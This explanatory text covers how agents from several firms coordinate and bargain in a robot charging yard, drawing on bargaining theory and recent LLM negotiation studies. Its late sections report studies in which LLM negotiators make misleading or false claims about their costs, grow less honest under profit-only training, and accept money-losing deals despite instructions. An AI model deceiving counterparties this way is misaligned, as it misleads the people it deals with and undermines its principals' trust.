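Hayler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents built on models such as GPT-5.2 could work with unfamiliar partners. The agents coordinated poorly even in simple tasks, whether the models chose each action directly or wrote a program to choose the actions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) revisited this result with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model wrote a program to play a cooperative game and could improve the program by running it against a copy, but never saw the partner's program.

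One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which players prepare meals together. On one layout, programs trained by ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 145 points with the partner they had trained with but −81 with a partner from a separate training run, because they had developed habits that other partners didn't share. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 with a copy of themselves and 172 with a program from a separate run. Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by models from different companies also worked well together.

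This overturns Hayler and colleagues' finding for current models, at least when the models write programs. Chirra and colleagues used newer models and also let them test and revise their code, so either change could have contributed. But newer models did better even within the same set-up. In the card game Yokai, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs averaged 4.7 points with partners from separate runs, and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 7.3. The players always shared one score, so the results don't show how the programs would treat a partner with conflicting interests.

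People can also give agents conventions to follow. In the card game Hanabi, human players often agree in advance on what each hint will mean. When Chirra and colleagues gave the models these conventions in plain English, the models turned them into code that played better than earlier methods did with a bot following the same conventions. The three firms could similarly agree on a page of rules and have each firm's model write its own program from it.

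In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of different models divided resources more efficiently than same-model pairs when the two agents' interests conflicted. The advantage narrowed as those interests became more compatible.

### Conventions in large populations

Groups far larger than the yard's can agree on a choice if it is simple enough. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again. The agents did not remember earlier rounds and were not told to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

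For nearly every model, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0.5 then joins the majority 55 per cent of the time, and one with β = 2 does so 69 per cent of the time.

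N agents can agree completely within a reasonable time only if β exceeds about (ln N)/2, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each model has a critical group size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

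*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributed the limit to perception. Agents followed a three-to-one majority perfectly in groups of every size tested, but they became worse at detecting a slight majority as the list grew longer. If perception is the cause, replacing the list with a count made by code should remove much of the limit. However, De Marzo and colleagues found no such decline when the models did simple counting tasks, so the cause is still unclear.

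These results are consistent with the failures in Berdoz and colleagues' game. De Marzo's agents had two options and changed one at a time, so they could reach agreement by following the majority. Berdoz's agents chose among dozens of numbers, moved simultaneously, and had to decide for themselves when to stop. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo said the results don't show that agents can already work together on complex tasks. De Marzo also warned that conformity alone can lead a population of individually aligned agents into a misaligned state.

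Language-model agents can develop a convention without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its last few meetings and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger population. Groups of 24 settled on one name with all four models tested, and groups as large as 200 also reached consensus.

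The researchers then added agents that always used a name other than the established one. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 70B, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2 70B. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory than the other models' agents, which may have made them easier to sway. Within each model, the critical share depended on which of the two names the group already used. A designer therefore can't assume that a convention will last just because most agents follow it.

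A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), recorded how likely each model was to choose either of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. For one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word 59.9 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 72.0 per cent for groups of ten, 98.1 per cent for groups of 100 and practically 100 per cent for groups of 1,000.

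Testing a single agent would not have predicted which word a group settled on. Some groups developed a strong preference although their members started with none, and others reversed their members' preference. With one pair of words, this reversal appeared only in groups of six or more Llama agents. Groups of different models could also settle on opposite words even when the models had nearly the same individual preference. Qwen and Phi groups chose "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his". Flint and colleagues didn't mix models in one group, so it is unclear which word a mixed group would choose.

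### When code should run the protocol

Code should make the decision whenever a fixed rule can settle it from information that all the agents have, such as when assigning goals from a shared table of distances or counting votes. The language model should handle the parts that need judgment. In the yard, each robot's model could examine a camera image of charger 2 and report "works" or "broken". PBFT software would then put the seven reports in the same order on every honest robot, and a fixed rule would turn them into a decision. No model would have to judge whether the group had agreed or when to stop. PBFT's 84 short messages per request would probably be much faster and cheaper than the 91 model calls for six rounds of SAC.

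The same division works when the robots have to judge one another's answers. The models can do the scoring, but code should drop the lowest scores, enforce the number of rounds, and ignore the confidence that senders report. Code is also better for handling possible liars. Berdoz and colleagues' result suggests that warning agents about liars in the prompt can make honest agents less likely to settle, whereas a filter can discard suspicious values without such a warning.

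Prompted agreement is reasonable if the agents are copies of one model, none of them gains from disrupting the group, and a clash would do little harm. For example, A1, A2 and A3 could use it to decide which of them takes the nearest waiting bay. Code should still limit them to one or two attempts and then pick a winner at random. All three robots need to use the same random seed, or they may pick different winners.

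For agents from different firms, a written convention that each firm turns into code is safer than relying on their models to find the same option obvious. The firms should test the programs against one another before using them and whenever one firm changes its model. If they let the models settle something by discussion, they should test the discussion with as many agents as will take part, including at least one that never changes its position.

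Some questions, such as which of three draft timetables is best, have no rule that gives the right answer. The models can discuss the drafts for a fixed number of rounds. Each robot then casts one vote, the robots use PBFT to agree on the list of votes, and code applies a tie-breaking rule that the firms chose beforehand. That way the yard has a timetable for the evening even if the models never agree.

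## Bargaining between two agents that want different things

Once the robots agree on which chargers work, their owners still have to divide the charging time. Suppose firm C needs none tonight, which leaves 10 charger-hours for firms A and B. Without a deal, their robots race for the chargers. Firm A expects to get 4 hours and firm B expects 2, while the other 4 are wasted because robots block one another. Both firms can therefore gain from a deal, although every hour that one gets is an hour the other doesn't. A third firm would complicate the bargaining, because two of the three could make a deal that excludes the other.

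### Setting up the negotiation

The firms should take five steps, the first four before anyone makes an offer.

1. **List the possible deals.** The list should include anything the firms value differently, such as early slots, right of way at the gate, and payments.
2. **Fix the disagreement point.** Both firms need to know what each of them gets if the talks fail.
3. **Choose a protocol.** It sets out who may make an offer, when, and what counts as accepting one.
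4. **Set a deadline.** If the firms have no deal by then, the disagreement point takes effect.
5. **Make the deal binding.** Both firms sign the same text, and the charger controllers grant only the slots in it. Otherwise firm A could use its early slots and then refuse to give up the late ones.

Two agents can often reach a better deal when they have more things to bargain over. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the example of Bill and Jack, who barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, mostly because the pen is worth 10 to Bill but only 1 to Jack.

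Negotiators often miss such trades. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In the treatment group, a language model then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it. Both accepted 87 per cent of the time. The firms could add this step at little risk, since either could refuse the revision and keep the original deal. But both would have to trust the go-between with their secrets.

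The protocol should separate binding offers from conversation. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, point out that a price mentioned in free conversation could be an offer, a suggestion or a remark about the market. In their system, agents make, accept and reject offers through separate commands, and messages are not binding.

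In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) wrote the rules of alternating offers into Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents from different developers, and added software that checks each message before delivery. Under the rules, both language models they tested reached agreement in all 30 trials, compared with about 97 and 93 per cent in free conversation. The gain was only one or two deals in 30, but the checks also made the outcomes vary less.

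### Influence without dominance

Neither firm can impose terms on the other. Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a deal needs everyone's consent, so any party can block it alone. Firm A need not accept less than 4 hours, and firm B need not accept less than 2, so a deal can give A from 4 to 8 hours.

Within that range, a firm gets more if it loses less by refusing, either because it has a better fallback or because it can wait longer. This gives it influence over the other firm but not dominance, since the other firm can still refuse.

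Nash assumes that neither party can affect the other without its consent. In the yard, however, firm A's robots could park beside the chargers and reduce what B would get in a race. Under Nash's solution, explained below, cutting B's fallback from 2 hours to 0 would raise A's share of the deal from 6 hours to 7 without changing A's own fallback. To remove this incentive, the firms can agree beforehand on a default timetable that the charger controllers enforce if the talks fail.

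### Nash's solution

Nash asked what two rational bargainers should expect to get if they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. The parties may also agree to a lottery between deals. Nash set four conditions, which Kıbrıs names as follows:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- **Symmetry:** if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
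- **Scale invariance:** the deal doesn't depend on the units or the zero point in which a party measures its payoff.
- **Contraction independence:** if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the parties still choose it.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement point. If firm A gets x hours, it gains x − 4 and firm B gains (10 − x) − 2, so the product is

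(x − 4)(8 − x).

The product (x − 4)(8 − x) is largest halfway between 4 and 8, so A gets 6 hours and B gets 4. If A's fallback rises to 6 hours, the product becomes (x − 6)(8 − x), and A gets 7. Each extra hour of fallback adds half an hour to A's share, so Firm A might gain more by renting a charger nearby than by arguing better.

The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that disagreement is worth 0 to each party and the deal with the largest product of payoffs is worth 1 to each. No possible deal then has payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the (1, 1) deal would have a product above 1. The possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose payoffs also add up to at most 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the parties to choose (1, 1) from that set. Removing the added deals leaves (1, 1) available, so by contraction independence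 the parties choose it from the original set too.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the same rule follows if we replace Pareto optimality with the requirement that both parties gain from the deal.

The calculation for the yard assumes that every hour is equally valuable and that both firms are indifferent to risk. Kıbrıs shows the effect of risk aversion with the example of a country that is negotiating to join the European Union and wants to keep a high tariff. Nash's solution sets the tariff at half the maximum if both sides are indifferent to risk, but at a third if the country's payoff is the square root of the tariff, which makes the country averse to risk. In general, a party does worse the more it fears that talks will break down.

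### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. Suppose firm B's two robots can use at most 5 hours between them. The deal that gives A 6 hours and B 4 is still possible, so Nash's solution doesn't change. But the most B could get has fallen from 6 hours to 5, while A could still get 8, and A might argue that this should affect the deal.

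*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different rule from a different set of four conditions. Each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain. Firm A could gain up to 4 hours over its fallback and firm B up to 3. The deal adds 4 hours in total, so each firm gets four-sevenths of its maximum gain. A ends up with about 6.3 hours and B with about 3.7. If B could use all the hours, both rules would give 6 and 4.

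Instead of contraction independence, the new rule satisfies a monotonicity condition. If the options improve so that one party could get more at every level of payoff for the other, that party shouldn't end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose the possible deals have payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and disagreement is worth 0 to both parties. Nash's solution is the last deal. If a deal worth (1, 0.7) becomes available, Nash's solution changes to that deal, and the second party drops from 0.75 to 0.7 even though its options have improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises both parties to about 0.77.

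Neither rule is fairer in every case, so the firms should choose one before they know which of them it favours. They should also consider what each firm could gain by lying. Under both rules, a firm gains by exaggerating its fallback, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule it also gains by exaggerating how many hours it can use.

### Patience and the order of offers

Nash's solution leaves out the exchange of offers. In Rubinstein's (1982) model, two parties, A and B, take turns proposing how to divide a gain, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each refusal delays the deal and multiplies its value by dA for A and by dB for B. These discount factors lie between 0 and 1 and are higher for more patient parties.

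Let a be A's share when A makes the offer, and b be B's share when B does. If B refuses A's offer, it can get b in the next round, which is worth dB × b to it now. A therefore has to offer exactly that much, and B faces the same calculation when it makes the offer:

a = 1 − dB × b

b = 1 − dA × a.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

a = (1 − dB) / (1 − dA × dB).

If both discount factors are 0.9, A gets 0.526 of the gain by going first. If B's factor is 0.8, A gets 0.714 by going first and 0.643 if B goes first, so here the difference in patience matters more than the order. In theory the first offer always succeeds, because both parties can work out what would follow a refusal.

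The same formula can also approximate Nash's solution. Suppose that delay does not reduce the value of a deal, but each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk that the talks collapse and the race for the chargers begins. Both factors are then 0.9, and the parties divide the 4 hours that the deal adds to their fallbacks. A goes first and gets 4 + 0.526 × 4, or about 6.1 hours. As the risk of collapse shrinks, A's total approaches the 6 hours in Nash's solution.

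A fallback has less influence if a party gets it only by choosing to leave. Suppose instead that each delay multiplies the value of all ten hours by 0.9 for both firms, and that either firm can walk out. Firm A would get about 5.3 hours by making the first offer, so its fallback of 4 hours doesn't increase its share, because B knows that A would do better to stay. The 6–4 split is therefore a reasonable forecast when the talks could actually collapse, but not when one side merely threatens to leave.

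A fixed deadline favours whoever makes the last offer. Suppose there are two rounds, A goes first, and each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk that the talks collapse. In the final round, B could take almost all of the 4 hours that the deal adds. A therefore has to offer B 3.6 of them in the first round, which leaves A with 4.4 hours in total. With a third round, A would make the last offer and get 7.64 hours. The firms can avoid this advantage by drawing lots just before the final offer to decide who makes it.

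### Conceding by rule

The monotonic concession protocol is a simple way for software agents to reach a deal. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. They agree if one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would. If not, each agent either repeats its proposal or offers the other a better one. If both repeat their proposals, the talks fail.

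Zeuthen's rule determines who should concede. Each agent calculates

(gain under its own proposal − gain under the other's proposal) / gain under its own proposal.

This fraction is the highest risk of breakdown that the agent should accept to hold out for its own proposal. The agent with the lower fraction concedes just enough to make the other agent's fraction the lower one. If the fractions are equal, the agents can toss a coin to decide who concedes.

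The table shows a negotiation in half-hour steps. Firm A opens by asking for 7.5 hours, and firm B opens by offering it 5.

| Round | Hours A asks for | Hours B offers A | A's figure | B's figure | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | A |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.25 | A |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | – | – | Agreement |

The firms reach Nash's solution because the firm with the lower figure always makes the proposal with the smaller product of gains. When it concedes, it replaces that proposal with one whose product is larger than the other firm's, and the concessions continue until no larger product is possible. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, lists several other ways to reach the same solution, including negotiation models by John Harsanyi.

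To apply Zeuthen's rule, each agent has to know the other's gains, and therefore the other's fallback. If firm B convinced firm A that B's fallback was 4 hours instead of 2, the same procedure would end at 5 hours each, and B would gain an hour from the lie.

### What private information costs

Suppose firm B holds a slot that firm A wants to buy. The slot is worth v to A and c to B. Each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $12, and each firm knows only its own. The slot should change hands whenever v is greater than c.

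Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a procedure in which the buyer and the seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Both have a reason to shade their prices. In one equilibrium, the prices are

bid = 2v/3 + 1 and asking price = 2c/3 + 3.

The firms then trade only if the slot is worth at least $3 more to A than to B. If it is worth $8 to A and $6 to B, A bids $6.33 and B asks for $7, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $2.

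We can find the total loss by measuring values in units of $12 and letting z be the difference v − c. The probability density of a positive z is 1 − z, so the expected gain is the integral of z(1 − z) over the trades that happen. This is 1/6 if all worthwhile trades happen and 9/64 if only those with z of at least 1/4 do. The firms realize 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 per cent, even though they complete only 9/16 of the worthwhile trades, because the trades they miss are the ones with the smallest gains.

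Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no procedure can rule out this kind of loss when a buyer and a seller have independent private values whose ranges overlap, so that neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile. No procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless someone else puts in money or one of them takes part at an expected loss. In the example with the slot, no unsubsidized procedure can realize more than 27/32 of the gains, even with a mediator or a better language model.

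The firms can reduce the loss by keeping less information private, for example by letting a trusted meter report battery levels. The limit also disappears if the ranges don't overlap. If the slot were always worth more than $6 to A and less than $6 to B, a fixed price of $6 would work every time.

### How well language models bargain

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity of goods and a payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but both agents knew the two discount factors. A deal was always worthwhile, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit didn't apply.

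The main comparison covered 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model. Liang and Xu measured the results against the Bayesian equilibrium, in which fully rational agents make the best use of what they know.

| | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
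| Share of possible gains, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models nearly always found a deal, and usually a good one, but they took too long. Software can complete a round of bargaining in seconds, so the delay matters mainly when each offer has to wait for a person's approval. A firm that requires such approval should limit the number of rounds.

Patience affected the split in the direction theory predicts, but less strongly. When the models' buyers were much less patient than the sellers, they got 40.2 per cent of the gains, compared with a benchmark of about 13 per cent. When they were much more patient, they got 70.9 per cent, compared with a benchmark of about 91 per cent. Who went first made little difference.

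Liang and Xu suggest that a firm can choose how patient to make its agent. When delay actually reduced payoffs only slightly, sellers did best on average if their prompts stated the true discount factor, but buyers built on five of the nine models did better if their prompts understated it. However, Liang and Xu also gave the stated factor to the other side's agent as a fact. A rival firm would have little reason to believe a stated factor, so the gains may not carry over outside the experiment.

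The choice of model mattered as well. In negotiations between top models from different companies, Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 per cent of the gains as a seller, and Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9 per cent. Testing each model against itself didn't show which would do better against a rival. A firm should therefore test its agent against the models the other side is likely to use.

### Bad deals behind a high deal rate

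Agents that reach deals at similar rates can get very different shares of the gains. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models negotiate with the same simulated opponent, 1,800 times each. When a deal was possible, 12 of the models reached one at least 95 per cent of the time, but their average share of the gains ranged from 52 to 69 per cent. GPT-4o mini got 19 per cent, and a fixed rule that moved 30 per cent of the way to its limit with each offer got 39 per cent.

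Every model did up to 6 percentage points worse when the opponent's messages gave clues to its attitude. Warm messages led agents to concede too much. But banning messages isn't clearly better. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, and the share of possible gains achieved fell from 95.4 to 92.8 per cent.

Some agents also accept deals that lose money. In Liang and Xu's main comparison, the least capable model from each company reached such deals in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, even though the prompt told agents to refuse them. The rate was 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. Liang and Xu conclude that prompt instructions are enough to prevent these deals in the stronger models.

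That conclusion looks too optimistic. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off, although it had access to its own value or cost. Pressure from a strong opponent can also cause such mistakes. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models. In a third of the negotiations, no deal could benefit both sides. In these, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a loss in 11.5 per cent of its negotiations with OpenAI's o3, compared with 2.3 per cent across all its opponents.

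A few lines of code can check every deal against the principal's limit. The check should run before the agent's acceptance becomes binding and, if it rejects the deal, return the decision to the agent while there is still time for another offer. In one conversation in *Who Should Know What?*, a safeguard blocked a bad trade and both agents got nothing.

A strong fallback in the prompt may not help either. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate over a house worth at least $225,000 to the seller and at most $235,000 to the buyer. They varied the strength of each side's alternatives and the time pressure across six scenarios. When the prompts included details of the house, GPT-4o mini's median price was $225,000 in all six, however strong the seller's position. These models are old, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that newer ones respond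 at least partly to bargaining power. A firm can still have code calculate the target price and use the model only for the conversation.

### Honesty and credulity

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how agents use private information. A buyer and a seller, both built on the same model, each sent a message and a price at the same time for up to six rounds. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In some trials both agents knew both price limits, and in others one or both knew only their own limit and the possible range of the other's. The ranges never overlapped, so a deal was always possible. Each of the five models reached a deal in at least 97.5 per cent of its 80 trials under each condition.

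With every model, the agent that knew both limits got the smaller share of the gains, although game theory predicts that it should get most of them. The buyer got 58 to 70 per cent when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got 62 to 68 per cent when only the buyer did.

The opening offers explain much of this. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with a price beyond the other agent's true limit, because it was aiming for the end of the possible range that favored it most. The informed agent knew that a deal was possible and conceded more than it needed to. In another test with GPT-5.2, removing the messages halved the uninformed buyer's advantage but hardly changed the uninformed seller's.

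A language model also scored the conversations from 0 to 4. Informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Uninformed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means the agent weighed claims critically and 3 means it tended to trust them. A second judge model ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but distinguished misleading from lying differently. The exact scores are therefore less reliable than the pattern.

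Firms shouldn't conclude that ignorance is an advantage, because the agents faced copies of themselves and a smaller model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used for training showed no such effect. A firm that knows the other side's limit should use code to compute an opening offer from it, because the models didn't do so themselves. It should also have its agent ignore any claim about costs or alternatives that the agent can't verify. In one conversation in *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 made a false claim about its cost. Its true cost was lower than all three of the buyer's offers.

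### What training changes

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by rewarding it only for its own share of the gains, and it became a tougher bargainer. Training a buyer that knew both limits lowered the price by about 0.45 of the gap between them. Training a seller that knew both limits raised the price by 0.35 or 0.47 of the gap, depending on the algorithm. With the larger increase, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money.

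The trained agents also became less honest, although the reward included no term for deception. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14 per cent of the total available. If firms A and B both trained their agents this way, they could waste charging time that their untrained agents would have shared.

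Bergemann and colleagues found a different problem when they trained two Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, then practised against GPT-4.1, with rewards for valid commands, consistent offers and their share of the gains.

The models learned to hold out through imitation. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the larger model initially took 39.4 per cent of the gains in completed deals, with a deal rate of 97.3 per cent. After imitation, sellers' shares rose to between 51 and 68 per cent, but the larger model's deal rate fell to 49.3 per cent. Its share multiplied by its deal rate gives its overall earnings, which fell from 38 per cent of the possible gains to at most about 34 per cent. Practice then raised its deal rate to 99.0 per cent, but its share fell to 40.2 per cent.

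Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. An agent got nothing for its share of the gains whether it walked away or accepted a loss, so it had no reason to prefer walking away. In situations with no worthwhile deal, the smaller model, as a seller against o3-mini, still made a deal 0.25 per cent of the time after imitation and 6.5 per cent after practice.

A firm that trains its own negotiator should therefore penalize losses directly and include situations where walking away is the right decision. It should also penalize false statements, because a reward based only on profit can teach an agent to make them. A firm that buys a trained negotiator should ask for its average earnings over all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal.

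## Dividing tasks and gains among three or more agents

On most nights firm C needs to charge too. Suppose the three firms have 12 charger-hours to divide and can't use any of them until they have a deal. A deal between two firms needs both to agree, but three firms first have to decide whether a deal needs all of them to agree or only two, and either choice causes problems.

### When every firm has a veto

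Suppose the firms take turns proposing a division, all three must accept it, and each refusal reduces the value of the hours by a tenth. Rubinstein's model of alternating offers has only one equilibrium when there are two firms, but with three, any division can be an equilibrium, even one that gives A 10 hours and B and C 1 hour each.

To see why, suppose all three firms expect the 10–1–1 division. They also expect that if a proposer asks for more than its expected share, another firm that was offered less than 6 hours will get all 12 in the next round. If B now proposes 4 hours each, the firms expect C to get everything next. Getting all 12 hours in the next round is worth 10.8 hours to C today, so C refuses the 4. In the next round, A and B agree to get nothing, because each expects to get nothing by refusing. B therefore ends up with nothing, whereas proposing 10–1–1 would have given it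 one hour. The same reasoning supports any other division, as long as at least half of the value remains after a refusal.

Carvalho (2015), in *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement*, credits the result to Shaked, who never published it, and to Herrero's 1985 thesis. Haller (1986) extended it to less patient players. Carvalho adds equilibria in which the players take any chosen number of rounds to agree, or never agree. In the equilibrium where they never agree, each proposer asks for everything, and each of the other players rejects any offer that gives that player less than everything. No player gains by giving way alone, because another would still refuse.

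The 10–1–1 split is only one possible outcome. Which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of one another, and theory can't determine that. If each firm ignored the history and always made the same offer when its turn came, only one equilibrium would remain. The firms would then get about 4.4, 4.0 and 3.6 hours in the order they propose, a ratio of 1 : 0.9 : 0.81. *Sequential Share Bargaining* describes a different procedure that also has unique equilibrium payoffs, however patient the players are. It settles the players' shares one after another, still with unanimous approval.

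Vetoes also encourage holdouts. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) let players declare in advance that they will reject anything below a chosen threshold, and each declaration binds with some probability. Under unanimity an inefficient equilibrium always exists, whereas under majority rule every equilibrium is efficient. This matters for firms that negotiate through software, because a programmer can write such a threshold into an agent in one line.

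### When two firms can outvote the third

If the seven robots vote by simple majority, any two firms have the four votes they need. Suppose the firms start with 4 hours each. A and B can vote for 6 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 7 hours and keep 5. A can then offer C 6 and keep 6.

Every division has this problem. A and B can improve on a division unless they already have all 12 hours between them, because otherwise they could take the rest and share it. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. Adding the three requirements counts each firm twice, so the firms would need 36 / 2 = 18 hours in total, but they have only 12. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on for all its members, and here it is empty.

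B and C can't reach the yard's five-vote quorum without A, so they can keep underbidding each other to be A's partner. As a result, the only division in the core gives A all 12 hours. The firms should therefore choose a division some other way and use the quorum only to record it.

People in this situation tend to form pairs. Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2025), in *Equal division among the few*, ran a three-person coalition experiment with an empty core and reshuffled the groups between rounds. More than 86 per cent of the coalitions that formed had two members. Coalitions of all three were common early on, but players often rejected them. Coalition members most often split the gains equally, and they did so much more often over time.

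### Rules that fix the outcome, and who pays for them

A rule about who may propose can produce a definite result under either voting system. The simplest is a fixed agenda, in which A makes one offer that the others can only accept or reject. Rubinstein (2004), in *Problem Set 9 (Extensive Games III)*, asks students to show that the proposer then gets everything, even though both of the others have a veto. They can't gain by refusing because they would then get nothing.

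Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, analysed how such rules affect the outcome. In their best-known model, a random draw picks the proposer in each round and a majority decides. Before the draw, each firm expects 4 hours on average. Waiting another round is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 hours, so the proposer offers 3.6 to one firm, keeps 8.4 and gives the third nothing, and the offer passes at once. This result assumes that the firms ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2018) note that people in laboratory experiments often make different offers and sometimes take longer to agree.

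What each firm gets if talks fail, its default, also affects the division, as it does between two firms. In the model of Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), a firm's equilibrium payoff always rises with its default under unanimity. Under majority rule a better default can lower the payoff, because the firm needs a larger share to agree and the others can reach a deal without it. Their experiments with three players supported several of these predictions but not all.

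The table shows how different rules would divide 12 hours. In the last two rows, each refusal again reduces the value by a tenth, and the firms ignore history.

| Rule | Proposer | Second firm | Third firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer, all must accept, nobody charges if it fails | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| One offer, all must accept, 4 hours each if it fails | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One offer, two votes are enough, 4 hours each if it fails | 8 | 4 | 0 |
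| Random proposer each round, two votes are enough | 8.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Random proposer each round, all must accept | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

*A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* analyses repeated division of a dollar when the previous division stands unless a majority votes to change it. It finds an equilibrium in which, from some point on, the proposer takes the whole dollar every round. An agent that gets nothing under the existing division loses nothing in that round by voting for another proposal that gives it nothing.

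For the yard, unanimity with a default of 4 hours each is the safest choice. The drawback is that a firm with an unusually busy evening has to buy extra hours from the others. The firms can still trade early slots for late ones, since any trade that all three accept leaves none of them worse off than the default.

### Contract Net: a manager for each task

The yard also has jobs to assign. Suppose B1 has a crate to take to the gate but too little charge to carry it. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, gives a procedure for finding another robot to do it:

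1. **Announcement.** B1 describes the job, says which robots are eligible, lists what a bid should contain and sets a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Idle robots rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. A2 and C1 send B1 their distance and battery level.
3. **Award.** B1 compares the bids and gives the job to A2. It can do this before the deadline if a bid is good enough.
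4. **Report.** A2 reports when it has finished, and can send interim reports. B1 can cancel the contract at any time.

B1 is the manager of this job and A2 is the contractor. If A2 finds a pallet in its way, it can announce the job of moving the pallet and award that job to C2. A2 is then both a contractor to B1 and a manager to C2. Any robot can take either role, so no single robot assigns all the jobs.

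When tasks are allocated by bidding, both the managers offering tasks and the agents bidding for them can choose whom to work with. In Smith's simulated sensor network, each sensor bid to the nearest manager it had received a message from, and each manager then chose among the bidders to get a mix of sensor types spread across its area.

Smith also dealt with several practical problems. Bids are binding, so a robot that wins two jobs must queue them. If no robot bids, the manager can ask the others to reply at once if they are busy, are ineligible or rank another job higher, so that it can decide whether to wait or relax its requirements. When most robots are busy, an idle one can advertise itself instead of waiting for an announcement. If A2 breaks down, B1 can detect the failure and announce the job again.

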